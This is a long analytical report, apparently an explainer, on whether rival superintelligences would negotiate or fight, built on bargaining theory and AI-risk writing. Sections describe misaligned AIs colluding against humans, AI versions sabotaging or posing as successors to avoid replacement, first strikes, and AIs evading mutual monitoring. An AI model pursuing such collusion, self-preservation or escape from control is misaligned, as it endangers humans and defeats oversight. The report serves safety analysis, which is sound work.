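# Would rival superintelligences negotiate or fight, and can anyone predict which?

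## The question, and why war between rational parties needs explaining

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including strategy and negotiation. A 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to establish the term, and later work such as *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites it for its definition. No such system exists, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still calls superintelligent AI a theoretical possibility. But some very rich companies are trying to build one. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang count several projects already under way. If more than one succeeds, the world could hold several superintelligences with different goals. They might divide the available resources by agreement, or one might destroy or disable the others.

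Most of the theory comes from political scientists, who have studied a version of this problem between states for decades. Research on the AI version is newer. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a field of research on how agents, human or machine, can improve their joint welfare when their interests partly conflict.

Rival systems are two or more superintelligences that have different goals and cannot ignore one another. A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes that represents what an agent wants, and an expected-utility maximiser picks the action with the highest average score. Suppose a system's utility is the number of units of computing hardware it controls. A guaranteed 55 units scores 55, while a 60% chance of 100 units and a 40% chance of nothing scores 60 on average, so the maximiser gambles. Here, a system "wants" whatever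 its choices tend to bring about. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) likewise treats AI systems as having preferences without making any claim about their inner states.

### One system or several

The question only comes up if several superintelligences of comparable power exist at the same time, which is far from certain. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the term "polarity problem" for the question of whether the outcome will be unipolar, with one system shaping the future, or multipolar, with several doing so.

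Their simplest model compares three durations. Lag time is how far the second system starts behind the first. Attack time is how long the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disempowers any rival without a defence. Defence time is how long the second system needs to get that defence working. The leader ends up alone if attack time is shorter than lag time plus defence time. If the second system starts 50 days late and needs 20 days to defend itself, the leader has 70 days, so an attack that takes 30 days succeeds and one that takes 100 days comes too late.

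The inequality favours the leader, because the second system must catch up as well as build a defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein calculate that someone who expects a lag of months, and attacks and defences that take days, should assign at least a 92% chance to only one system surviving. They chose those inputs to illustrate the model, so the 92% is not a forecast. The model also assumes that the two systems cannot avoid conflict by bargaining, which is the point in dispute here.

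The available data on how long the lag would be come from today's much weaker systems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led its index of model capabilities for about a year after March 2023, and that the second-longest lead lasted a little over three months. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, published by The Decoder, reports that the top place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. The leaders are therefore close together, at least on benchmarks. How much a seven-week lead matters depends on how long an attack takes to prepare. It would be long enough if preparation took a weekend, but not if it took a year.

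The gap could also widen. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if AI progress suddenly accelerates, since those months might separate roughly human-level systems from vastly better ones. Economic growth could widen the gap peacefully. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a period in which growth keeps speeding up, so that whoever is ahead pulls further ahead. The leading country could end up producing more than 99% of world output, though only if it tried hard to. That analysis concerns countries, but the arithmetic of growth is the same whoever runs the economy.

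The question is uninteresting when one side is far more powerful than the other. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, points out that strategic models of conflict don't apply to humans who step on ant-hills, because the stronger side's losses from conflict shrink towards zero as the gap in power grows. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a similar argument about humans and superintelligent AI. It argues that negotiation works when both parties have enough to gain from it, and that strong imbalances of power between human groups have generally gone badly for the weaker group.

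### What could happen between them

Suppose, then, that two rival systems of roughly comparable power do exist. Five outcomes are worth separating.

- They strike a bargain. They might split the resources, or they might build a joint successor, a new system that pursues an agreed mix of their goals.
- They fight openly until one wins or both stop.
- They settle into an armed standoff, in which each could badly damage the other and neither attacks.
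- They avoid each other, because each has enough to do elsewhere.
- One disables the other before any fight takes place, as in the model of lag and attack times.

Real cases could mix these. A standoff works much like a tacit bargain, and a limited fight can end in a negotiated split.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that great powers already face a similar standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that bids for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, much as nuclear powers expect retaliation. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* uses examples from nature to argue that powerful agents with divergent goals mostly end up in mutual benefit, conflict avoidance or indifference. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system of broadly human ability.) But many of the animals in those examples live off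 different resources. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* instead uses the comparison of invasive species, which move into a niche that something else already occupies. Two superintelligences that both run on chips and electricity look more like invasive species, unless their goals lead them to seek different resources.

Physical conflict between AI systems could include much more than fighting between armies. A system needs chips, power and cooling to run, so a rival can cripple it by sabotaging those things, or take its hardware and use it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of actions that states could take to stop each other's AI projects: espionage; covert sabotage, such as stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or quietly degrading a training run; open cyberattacks on datacentres and power plants; missile strikes or other physical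 attacks on the same targets; and finally wider war. Rival systems could take most of the same actions against each other. Goldstein expects much of a conflict involving AI to be digital, with the two sides contesting access to information or control over large parts of the internet.

### Fearon's puzzle

Every rung on that ladder involves some loss, and burnt-out chips are of no use to the winner either. The modern theory of war, which Fearon (1995) set out for states in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from this fact. Both sides know before a war starts that it will bring losses, and both would do better to agree at the outset to whatever settlement it finally produces. Why, then, do rational parties ever fight?

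Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes everything, A wins with probability 0.6, and each side loses 10 by fighting. War is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A does better than war with any share above 50, and B does with any share above 30, which leaves A less than 70. So both do better than war with any split that gives A between 50 and 70.

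In general, call A's chance of winning *p*, set the whole prize equal to 1, and write *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> for the two sides' costs. War is worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. Both sides prefer any share for A between

*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>

to fighting. This interval is the bargaining range, and its width is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, the total cost of the war. As long as war costs anything at all, the range exists.

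The range can be narrow, however. The costs in the formula are relative to what is at stake, so a huge prize makes the same damage count for less. If war costs each side only 1 in the example, the range shrinks to between 59 and 61. The range can also be lopsided. If A has a 95% chance of winning and the costs are back at 10, war is worth −5 to B, who would rather accept nothing than fight, and A will take no less than 85. Both sides still prefer some deals to war, but those deals leave B with at most 15, which B might reasonably call surrender.

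Goldstein uses a slightly different version, in which war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize and the winner keeps the rest. A's share can then lie anywhere between *p*(1 − *d*) and 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), a range of width *d*. If *p* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.2, the range is 48% to 68%.

Neither version determines where in the range the parties would settle. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* suggests a split roughly in proportion to military strength, which would give A about 60 in the first example. That is a natural guess, but A would prefer to get 69 and B would prefer to concede only 51.

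Some plausible explanations of war don't solve this puzzle. One is that superintelligences would fight because no higher authority could stop them. Scholars of international relations had long said this about states, but Fearon replied that it explains why nothing prevents a war, not why anyone would want one when both sides would do better with a deal. He makes the same objection to the claim that war breaks out when both sides expect to gain from it. In the example, A expects 50 from war and B expects 30, yet a range of deals would give each side more than that.

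### What the model assumes, and how bargaining still fails

Fearon's result rests on assumptions that he thinks are mild for states. They deserve a second look for machines.

He treats each party as unitary, meaning a single decision-maker that bears the consequences of its own choices. Real governments often don't fit this assumption, since leaders can enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. A single AI system with one utility function would fit better than any government does. But Goldstein notes that a party might also be a swarm of identical agents, or something like a corporation or government made up of different AIs. In the last case, the AIs that choose war could again be different from those that suffer from it.

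The result also assumes that the parties are rational and know that there is some true probability that one of them would win, even if their estimates of it differ. Fighting itself must be bad for each of them, so the result does not cover an agent that enjoys fighting for its own sake. They also can't have a taste for risk. Fearon compares a leader with such a taste to a compulsive gambler, and doubts that many have existed. Nobody knows whether the same would hold for AI systems, and the assumption matters a lot. In the 60–40 contest, suppose that war does no damage and that each side's utility is the square of its share. A's 60% chance of everything is then as good to it as a certain share of about 77, and B's 40% chance is as good as about 63. No peaceful division can give both sides that much, because the two shares add up to about 140 and there are only 100 to divide.

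Lastly, the prize must be divisible, or the parties must have some way to make up the difference. The standard theory gives four reasons why rational parties might still end up fighting:

- Private information: each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and can gain by bluffing about them.
- Commitment problems: both sides want a deal, but one of them would later gain by breaking it and nothing can stop it.
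- Indivisible stakes: the assumption of a divisible prize fails, because only a few splits are possible and none of them falls inside the range.
- Miscoordination: each side ties itself in advance to a different acceptable deal, and the two demands clash.

Fearon explains war between rational parties almost entirely by private information and commitment problems. He considers indivisibility a logically sound explanation but rarely a convincing one, because parties can usually compensate each other in some other way or draw lots. He mentions that Mafia families have avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. In the example, a lottery that gives A the whole prize with probability 0.6 is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, so both prefer it to war. Clifton points out in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that after the lottery, the loser has no reason to hand over the prize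 unless something binds it to the result. An indivisible prize therefore often leads to a commitment problem.

Clifton also applies the whole scheme to AI systems, which he models as expected-utility maximisers, and adds miscoordination to Fearon's list. He argues informally that, apart from a few implausible edge cases, only the failures on this longer list can lead such agents into a conflict that leaves them all worse off than some available alternative. If he is right, anyone who predicts a war between superintelligences has to explain which of these failures would cause it, or why at least one side would not see the war as a loss.

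Erik Gartzke's reply to Fearon, *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that the failures Fearon identifies are necessary for war but not sufficient. States often face uncertainty and weak commitments without fighting, and on his account, whether a particular dispute becomes a war is close to random.

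## The case that they would negotiate

Some writers on AI turn Fearon's puzzle into a prediction. States may stumble into wars that leave everyone worse off, they argue, but superintelligences would reason too well to make that mistake. Versions of the argument have circulated online since at least 2017, and its defenders put it roughly like this:

1. War wastes resources that both sides want.
2. Two agents choose to fight only if they have different beliefs about how the war would go. At least one of them must then be wrong, and the error will hurt it.
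3. Sufficiently rational agents get rid of errors like that, so they will come to agree on the likely outcome of a war.
4. Once they agree, they can divide the resources in the same proportion and keep what the war would have burned.
5. So sufficiently rational agents never go to war.

In the earlier example, where war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, a split of 60 to 40 gives each of them 10 more than fighting would. Dividing the stakes by the odds of winning works for any odds and any losses from fighting, because each side gets what it would have won on average, without those losses.

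Each system ends up with more hardware under the deal, even if neither likes the other or has any notion of fairness. This holds even if one wants only paperclips and the other wants only proofs of theorems.

A toy model from Erdil, in *Why War*, extends the result to agents with diminishing returns, meaning that each extra unit of resources is worth no more to them than the last. Let *u* be A's utility for its share of the prize, and *c* the fraction that a war wastes. Then

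*p* · *u*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(0) ≤ *u*(*p*(1 − *c*)) < *u*(*p*).

The left-hand side is what war is worth to A. The middle is the value of getting the war's average result for certain, which an agent with diminishing returns values at least as much as the gamble. The right-hand side is the value of a peaceful share equal to A's chance of winning, which is larger because no resources have been destroyed. The same holds for B. As Erdil notes, this proves that if war is ever rational, some feature of the model must not hold in that case.

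Diminishing returns can make a deal possible even if war does no damage. Suppose each system's utility is the square root of its share, and A has a 60% chance of winning everything in a war. That chance is worth the same to A as a guaranteed 36% share, and B's 40% chance is worth a guaranteed 16%. Both would therefore accept any split that gives A between 36% and 84%. The risk-loving agents described earlier are the opposite case, since no peaceful split was good enough for them. A system that wants as many paperclips as possible, and values the trillionth as much as the first, is exactly between the two cases.

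### Agreeing on the odds

The argument's weak point is its premise that capable reasoners will agree on how a war would go. Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and B thinks its own chance is 60%, A expects 60 from war and B expects 50, and no division of the prize gives them both that much.

Political scientists call this mutual optimism. Fey and Ramsay's *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) describes a line of scholarship that traces wars to these inconsistent expectations, which arise because each side has information the other lacks. Other scholars explain the end of wars the same way, arguing that the two sides fight until their estimates converge and then settle. On that account, war is partly a hugely destructive way to make a forecast, and systems that could make the forecast by other means would have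 much less reason to fight.

Fey and Ramsay doubt that mutual optimism can explain wars between rational parties. If a careful reasoner still wants to fight, it probably knows something its opponent doesn't, so each side should lower its estimate of its own chances when it sees that the other is willing to fight. They show that mutual optimism never leads to war if war can happen only when both sides reject a settlement. This supports the case for negotiation, but the condition is restrictive. One system can start a war on its own by attacking, and a surprise attack gives the other side no chance to revise its estimate.

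Even if two systems shared all their information, they might start from different prior probabilities and so never reach the same forecast. Defenders of the argument reply that a disagreement about probabilities has the same effect on choices as a difference in what the systems care about, which is a normal reason to trade. For example, a system that thinks a coin has a 90% chance of landing heads makes the same choices as one that gives heads 50% but cares nine times as much about what happens if the coin lands heads. Each system would take more of its share in the circumstances it considers likely. If one gives some circumstance zero probability, the other can have everything in that circumstance.

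The trick works for a coin, but it is much less clear how to apply it to a war, where thousands of uncertain facts interact. It also requires each system to know the other's utility function. The two sides would still have to haggle over terms, because the trick doesn't give them a single forecast to use in dividing the resources.

The conclusion also risks becoming true by definition. When critics describe ways in which two clever systems might end up fighting, defenders sometimes reply that agents who predictably miss out on a gain they could both have had aren't rational. If "rational" is defined that way, it is an open question whether a real superintelligence would be rational, and being very good at reasoning may not be enough. Human traders rely on courts and property law to enforce contracts. Two perfect reasoners without courts would have the same problem that human traders have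 where enforcement is patchy. Each would have to assume that the other would take advantage of the gaps, and some profitable deals would never happen.

Private information raises a similar worry, since each system has a reason to bluff. Defenders reply that the rivals could test each other's claims with a mock war or an inspection, and that a system with a hidden advantage could demand a larger share on condition that it proves the advantage. Critics answer that an information gap bad enough to make agents fight might also stop them from agreeing to the inspection.

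### Arms races as a form of waste

If the terms of a deal depend on what would happen in a war, each side can improve its terms by getting better at war. For example, a benevolent superintelligence that suspects its neighbour of being a paperclip maximiser might fear that the neighbour will try to switch it off. It uses some of its resources to guard its power supply, and makes sure that the neighbour notices. If the neighbour does the same, both may lose a lot of resources to these defences even if they never fight.

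If each side puts 15 of the 100 into weapons and the odds stay at 60 to 40, only 70 is left to divide. A gets 42 and B gets 28, when they could have had 60 and 40 by settling at the start. The waste argument therefore counts against a wasteful armed standoff as well as open war. Its defenders conclude that the systems would work out in advance how the arms race and the war would go, and skip both. A rival able to ruin half of what the benevolent system values would get a correspondingly better deal without having to ruin anything.

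This is logical but difficult. The two systems have to predict the effect of weapons that neither has built yet, and start negotiating before the build-up is well under way. The side that expects to do worse in the negotiations may prefer to stall while it gathers strength. A system that concedes more to neighbours with dangerous weapons also gives them a reason to acquire such weapons.

### When their goals overlap

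The argument so far assumes that the systems have no interest in one another's success. Humans usually cooperate partly because they expect to benefit and partly because they care somewhat about the other person. AI systems with partly similar goals would have something like the second reason too. A system that values scientific discovery and beautiful buildings would get some value from a rival that fills its own territory with laboratories, even if the rival has no interest in architecture.

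A simple calculation suggests that fighting becomes less attractive as the difference between two systems' goals shrinks, even though each would still like the whole universe arranged in its own way. The calculation, which follows, is an illustration made for this report and not a published result.

Let *s* be the goal overlap, meaning how much a system values a unit of resources its rival controls compared with a unit it controls itself. If *s* is 1, the system values resources equally whichever of them controls them. If *s* is 0, anything the rival controls is worthless to it, and if *s* is −1, each unit the rival controls is as bad for the system as a unit of its own is good. Assume both systems have the same *s*. As in Goldstein's version of the bargaining model, war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize and the winner takes what remains.

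Set the prize at 1 and suppose a deal gives A a share *x*. A values its own share at *x* and B's share at *s*(1 − *x*), so the deal is worth

*s* + (1 − *s*)*x*

to A. If they fight, A wins with probability *p* and gets 1 − *d*. Otherwise B gets 1 − *d*, which A values at *s*(1 − *d*). War is therefore worth

(1 − *d*)[*s* + (1 − *s*)*p*]

to A. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for *x* gives the smallest share that A would accept:

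*x*<sub>min</sub> = (1 − *d*)*p* − *ds*/(1 − *s*).

B's smallest acceptable share is the same with 1 − *p* in place of *p*. The bargaining range is whatever is left of the prize after subtracting both minimum shares, and the *p* cancels out:

width = *d*(1 + *s*)/(1 − *s*).

Each side's share must be between nothing and the whole prize, so the range can't be wider than the prize. The table gives the results for two evenly matched systems and a war that destroys a tenth of the prize.

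| Goal overlap *s* | Width of the bargaining range | Shares for A that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | none | none (at 50% both are indifferent) |
| −0.5 | about 3% | about 48% to 52% |
| 0 | 10% | 45% to 55% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 35% to 65% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 5% to 95% |

Overlap widens the range in two ways. A system gains only 1 − *s* by capturing a unit of resources from its rival, since it already got some value from that unit, so there is less to fight for. Destruction also hurts more, because each system loses value even when its rival's resources are destroyed. Once *s* rises above roughly 0.82 in this example, each system would rather let its rival have everything than fight. If the systems are unevenly matched, one end of the range can reach 0% or 100% of the prize at a lower *s*. With *p* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.8, A's share can be anything from 14% to 100%, a width of 86% instead of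 the 90% for evenly matched systems.

At the other end of the table, where *s* = −1, there is no gap left to bargain over. Each system dislikes its rival's gains as much as it values its own, so any gain for one is an equal loss for the other, and destroying the rival's resources no longer counts as waste.

A description of the two goals is a poor guide to *s*. One system might want paperclips 3 centimetres long and the other might want them 4 centimetres long, with neither valuing the wrong size. These goals sound almost identical, but *s* is 0. The overlap could also shrink as the systems get more powerful. Two systems might agree about nearly every situation that comes up on Earth but disagree completely about the best use of a galaxy, in which case the value of *s* that matters is the one for galaxies.

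The systems' goals might also converge. A system could have reason to rewrite its own utility function to make itself easier for others to deal with, and strong competition might lead several systems to adopt nearly the same one. This would work only if each system could see at least part of the others' utility functions.

### An enforcer for the great powers

Many human deals lack anyone to enforce them. *Freeing Thucydides* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that AI could enforce such deals and so end rivalry between great powers. Its title refers to the Thucydides trap, the danger of war when a rising power threatens to overtake an established one. The essay credits the main idea to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris.

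The case for negotiation starts from the observation that states would all be better off if they all stopped paying for armies. They keep their armies because of a commitment problem, which is that a country that disarms has only its neighbours' promises to protect it. Inside a country, the government solves this problem by punishing people who break contracts. States have occasionally built an enforcer above themselves, as when the American states handed their military power to a federal government, but rival great powers have never had an institution that all of them would trust with their weapons.

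An AI in charge of those weapons might be able to guarantee that it would follow fixed rules indefinitely. *Freeing Thucydides* argues that the competition can therefore end in two ways. Either one power outgrows all the others, or the powers become unsure who would win and let their AIs negotiate a deal in which everyone gives up hard power for good. In both cases, a single system with no natural lifespan ends up controlling the world's military force. The negotiations might begin with small agreements that grow into larger ones, and the essay predicts that the process would be fast by human standards once it started.

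Such a deal requires AIs capable of constructing it and human leaders who trust them. The essay treats trust as the smaller problem, because by then leaders will already rely on AI to run their armies and economies. They also need only enough trust to prefer the deal to being hopelessly outgunned in a few months. The essay sees mutually exclusive goals as a minor obstacle to constructing the deal, since rational agents would prefer a suitably weighted lottery to a costly fight. It considers checking what an AI will really do a more serious problem, but argues that the parties need only enough verification to make the deal a better bet than war. It tentatively guesses that sufficiently powerful AIs could construct such a deal.

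This claim is more modest than saying that superintelligences never fight. The essay gives a mechanism but allows that it might work too slowly, with one side gaining a decisive lead while the others are still verifying. It also mostly concerns human powers that use AI as a tool. If the AIs themselves are the rivals, an enforcer has to come from somewhere else, or they have to build one together. An early message titled *trade or merge?* suggested that two AIs might find it more efficient to build a joint successor than to keep trading.

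A reader of *Freeing Thucydides* objected that it skips the obvious possibility that, as the stakes rise, the parties will find the risk of losing intolerable and attack before reaching any agreement. On this view, the outcome depends on whether AI improves coordination faster than it raises the danger of someone taking everything, and the essay estimates neither speed. It does acknowledge that faster change makes promises harder to keep, but argues that faster change also increases the pressure to negotiate. Both effects are plausible, and the essay doesn't show which would be larger.

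Another reader drew an optimistic conclusion. Many gloomy forecasts about the far future assume that competition never ends, so whoever expands most ruthlessly wins. If powerful parties can make lasting deals, those selection pressures get much weaker, and the future depends more on what the parties choose. But according to the essay, a settlement serves whoever holds power when the parties sign it, and if the AIs are loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries, the leaders could take everything from everyone else and make the arrangement permanent.

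### Deals that leave humans out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, expects superintelligences to cooperate with one another and thinks this is bad for humanity. In a list of reasons why AI is likely to be lethal, he wrote that if humanity shared a world with twenty superintelligences with different utility functions, the natural equilibrium would be for the twenty to cooperate with each other but not with humanity.

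He was attacking the hope that people could stay safe by creating many AIs of similar strength and letting them restrain each other. The Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future* expresses a similar hope, modeled on the checks and balances of the US constitution. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes how he and the book could both be partly right. The AIs might deal with one another by voluntary agreement, with proper checks and balances, but still treat humans as an unchecked government would.

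Yudkowsky thinks the twenty would have something to gain from working together even if their goals differed, as long as their utility functions weren't direct opposites. He imagines each one simulating a range of minds that the others might have, and cooperating if enough of those minds would cooperate in return. Humans can't model a superintelligence well enough to take part. If they could, he adds, they wouldn't need twenty AIs, because they could negotiate safely with just one.

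In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis reviews the technical versions of this argument before offering a simpler one. (A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what people want.) The most exotic version assumes that there are only so many ways to reason well. As the systems improve, they make decisions in increasingly similar ways, until each can predict the others by examining its own reasoning. Each then realises that if it decides to cooperate, the others will too, so they can conspire without communicating. A plan to fake cooperation and then cheat would fail because every other system would come up with the same plan.

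Ruthenis compares this to suspects being questioned separately. Two of them know each other well enough to invent matching alibis, while a third, whom they barely know, tells a different story and gets caught. This happens because the first two can't guess what he will say, not because they want to harm him.

Superintelligences might well converge on the same beliefs about physics, but it is a much stronger claim that they would also use the same method to choose actions in a dilemma. Systems with different designs and training could still differ in the respects that matter for trust.

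Ruthenis makes a simpler argument that doesn't depend on any of this. Powerful parties communicate with one another faster and more often than they do with weak ones, so they have more chances to press their interests, and the result gradually comes to suit them. In his story, a member of a pre-industrial tribe tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. The powers hate each other far more than they hate the tribe, but they meet many times between one audience with the tribe and the next. In those meetings one side hints at the tribe's offer to score a point, the other grows suspicious and makes a counter-offer, and eventually they divide the territory between them.

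This is a convincing explanation of why the weak do badly, but less convincing evidence that the strong will get along, because colonial powers also fought each other repeatedly. Britain and France were in constant contact and still went to war over North America. Frequent contact between superintelligences might leave humans with nothing, whether or not it prevented war between them.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), considers the hope that a society of AIs would need property rights, and that these would protect human property too. It argues that two AIs can agree to leave each other's property alone without including ours. An AI that took human property would not look like a thief to the others, any more than a farmer who takes eggs from a hen looks like a thief to his neighbours.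 AIs might also be able to inspect each other's minds, or redesign themselves so that other AIs could see they were trustworthy. Humans could do neither, and could not tell a fair proposal from a swindle.

The supplement adds a thought experiment about a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the important decisions. Nobody can say how or when the humans would take over, but they very likely would. Even so, If Anyone Builds It doesn't firmly predict a society of cooperating AIs. It says the number of comparable superintelligences is hard to predict, and in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI* the supplement gives one system pulling ahead as the best guess. It also says the difference would probably matter little for people, since a group of AIs could carry out much the same plan at humanity's expense as a single one.

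By the same reasoning, AIs that fall behind are in danger. Suppose several AIs live peacefully in a human economy because none of them could win a fight, and one then invents a weapon that could kill all humans but not its rivals. People who share Yudkowsky's view expect it to use the weapon and go on dealing or competing with the other AIs. They expect it to destroy its rivals too if the weapon could do so, unless it had already bound itself not to. On this view, deals last while the parties are roughly equal or have bound themselves to keep them.

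### Could humans get a seat at the table?

Several replies describe ways humans could be included in the bargain. If even one of the twenty AIs sides with people, it can expose the others' plot. Some AIs might also be partly aligned, meaning they care somewhat about human interests. One reader of *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argued that these AIs would form a natural coalition around their shared concern for human welfare, and that the misaligned ones would have to form a looser counter-coalition. The reader compared the two sides to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. In the earlier calculation, the partly aligned AIs would have a higher overlap with humans and with one another, so they would gain more from sticking together.

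This seems the most promising of the replies, but it depends on some of the AIs being at least partly aligned. If all twenty are indifferent to people, one will inform on the others only if it expects to get more from humans than from the other nineteen. Ruthenis doubts that humans could offer enough, since in his analogy the colonial powers can always offer more than the tribe can.

Laws and habits of cooperation might also develop gradually while AIs are still weak enough to need human goodwill, and the AIs might keep them later because everyone is used to them. Critics respond that superintelligences could easily negotiate new rules among themselves once they no longer needed the old ones.

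*AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes changing the incentives by giving AIs economic rights. These would allow long-run, small-scale trade between humans and AIs, and the gains from trade would far exceed the gains from war, much as economic ties are supposed to keep the peace between countries. This is the waste argument applied to humans and AIs. One objection is that very capable AIs with property rights might soon own all the property. Another is that AIs may gain little from trade if humans have little to sell that a superintelligence couldn't make for itself.

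### Drexler's dissent

The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, objected that worries about collusion between AIs had led people to give up on otherwise promising ways to control them. In his view, ruling out those methods would require something close to a theorem, and general talk about smart entities isn't enough.

Drexler avoids the word "superintelligences" because it suggests a set of minds, each with its own long-term goals. He prefers to speak of systems that perform tasks at a superintelligent level. He treats intelligence as a property, like the ability to solve problems, that a system can have without being a unified agent that wants to control anything. His example is large language models, whose basic training rewards accurate predictions of text. They can simulate agents, but that training gives them no obvious reason to seek power. If superintelligent-level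 systems were all like this, there would be no rivals in the sense that the negotiation argument requires, because the systems would have no stakes of their own to divide or collude over.

Yudkowsky agreed that nobody was going to produce a proof. Among all possible minds, he said, there must be some set of twenty superintelligences in which one betrays the rest, and there are also sets in which all twenty cooperate with humanity. He was concerned with which minds people can create with current training methods, because those methods produce enormous arrays of numbers that no one understands. He could believe that some fairly weak systems built this way would fail to cooperate with each other. But he wanted to know how anyone could use them to stop stronger systems from destroying the world six months later.

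Drexler answered that such systems could still be excellent at bounded tasks, including engineering design, strategic planning and exercises in which one team attacks and another defends. People could use them to build strong physical defences before any hostile superintelligence exists. The defenders would move first, with as many resources as they wanted, and could limit what a future attacker could use. Even a more powerful system's plans would then have little effect.

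Yudkowsky was pessimistic about any plan of this kind, but thought the odds would be a little better with a single AI that thinks only about nanotechnology, plus an alarm that goes off if it begins to think about minds. He considered it much more dangerous to have AIs spy on one another and detect each other's deceptions, because that work requires thinking about other minds and how to deceive them.

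## The case that they would fight

People who predict war often start from the same kind of AI as people who predict a deal, a system that pursues one goal without limit and plans far ahead. A paperclip maximiser would turn every atom it can reach into paperclips, and a pencil maximiser would turn the same atoms into pencils. In one popular version of the argument, the result is a battle royale in which each system threatens all the others, as well as humanity, and they eventually fight until only one goal is left.

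These single-minded maximisers come from the standard case for AI risk. The argument assumes them to show what else would follow if that case were right, and its author may not believe in them.

### Red and blue paperclips

The rivals could be successive versions of one company's AI, because developers regularly replace old versions with new ones that may have slightly different goals. Suppose the first version values only blue paperclips, and a small design change makes the second value only red ones. If the second version wins, it fills the universe with red paperclips, which are worthless to the first. The second version has fewer bugs and better training data, so the first version's only chance is to act early, through sabotage, open war or secretly posing as its successor. A test build has even less time, because its developers are almost certain to shut it down and replace it with an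 altered version.

As with the paperclips of different lengths, the two goals sound almost identical but don't overlap at all, because colour is a strict requirement for both programs. If colour were only a bonus, with each program giving 1.1 points to a clip of its own colour and 1 point to a clip of the other, the blue system would get about 91% of its best possible score from an entirely red universe. A war with even odds that destroyed a tenth of the resources would leave it with about 86% on average, so it would score higher by surrendering everything than by fighting. A small difference in specification can therefore leave two goals overlapping almost completely or not at all. Nobody knows which would be more common between successive versions of a real AI system.

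Calling the two systems "mortal enemies" is too strong, even if their goals don't overlap. The blue maximiser gains nothing from red paperclips, but it loses only the wire used to make them. One reply to the battle-royale argument is that the two systems could agree to fill the universe with 70% red clips and 30% blue ones, in line with their relative power. They could also settle on purple clips, but this would help only if both put some value on them. The claim that only one goal can win assumes that the systems can't divide the resources, but wire is easy to divide.

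A sceptic answered that two human superpowers can't guarantee world peace by signing a contract, and that two AIs couldn't either, because each would keep scheming to get the other's share. This is a better objection, but it concerns trust rather than incompatible goals. A deal between successive versions of an AI faces another difficulty, because the second version may not exist yet when the first is deciding what to do. The first could then make a deal only with the developers who plan to replace it.

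### The temptation to strike first

The battle-royale argument illustrates the trust problem with a payoff matrix. Two AIs both plan to defeat humanity and then fight each other for control. The numbers are each AI's percentage chance of winning in the end, with A's chance first.

| | B strikes first | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A strikes first** | 20, 20 | 51, 10 |
| **A waits** | 10, 51 | 50, 50 |

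If both superintelligences wait and build their power together, they are sure to beat the humans and then have an even chance against each other. A surprise attack helps the attacker slightly and badly damages the victim. If both strike, each has a 20% chance of taking control, and presumably neither does in the other 60% of cases.

If B waits, A gets 51 by striking and 50 by waiting. If B strikes, A gets 20 by striking and 10 by waiting. A does better by striking in both cases, and so does B, so they both strike and get 20 each when they could have had 50 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which betrayal is each side's best choice whatever the other does, even though both would do better if they both cooperated.

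These numbers are invented, and the conclusion is sensitive to one of them, the single point an attacker gains by betraying a peaceful rival. If other AIs would retaliate, and the attacker lost 5 points as a result, striking a peaceful rival would be worth only 46. Two systems that trusted each other would then both do best by waiting. But waiting is still a disaster if the other side strikes, so A should wait only if it thinks there is more than a 71% chance that B will wait too.

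The pessimists doubt that anyone would punish an AI for betraying its ally. They think only a third AI would be strong enough, and it would want to destroy both of them anyway. They also expect alliances to break up for other reasons. An AI whose goal requires living humans would have to betray a partner that plans to kill everyone. An AI that wants people's trust can gain it, and weaken a competitor, by exposing its partner's plans. An AI that is falling behind its allies may attack before the gap widens.

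AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a fictional scenario in which an alliance holds. Two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2, conspire against the United States and its mostly trustworthy AI, Elara-3. According to the scenario's commentary, each conspirator's best policy would be to cooperate while that is useful and then betray the other once it can seize power alone. But neither ever gets strong enough to do that. The 51 for striking first in the matrix would be much lower here, because the attacker would lose an ally, but only as long as each AI needs the other.

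### Why a weak system might attack early

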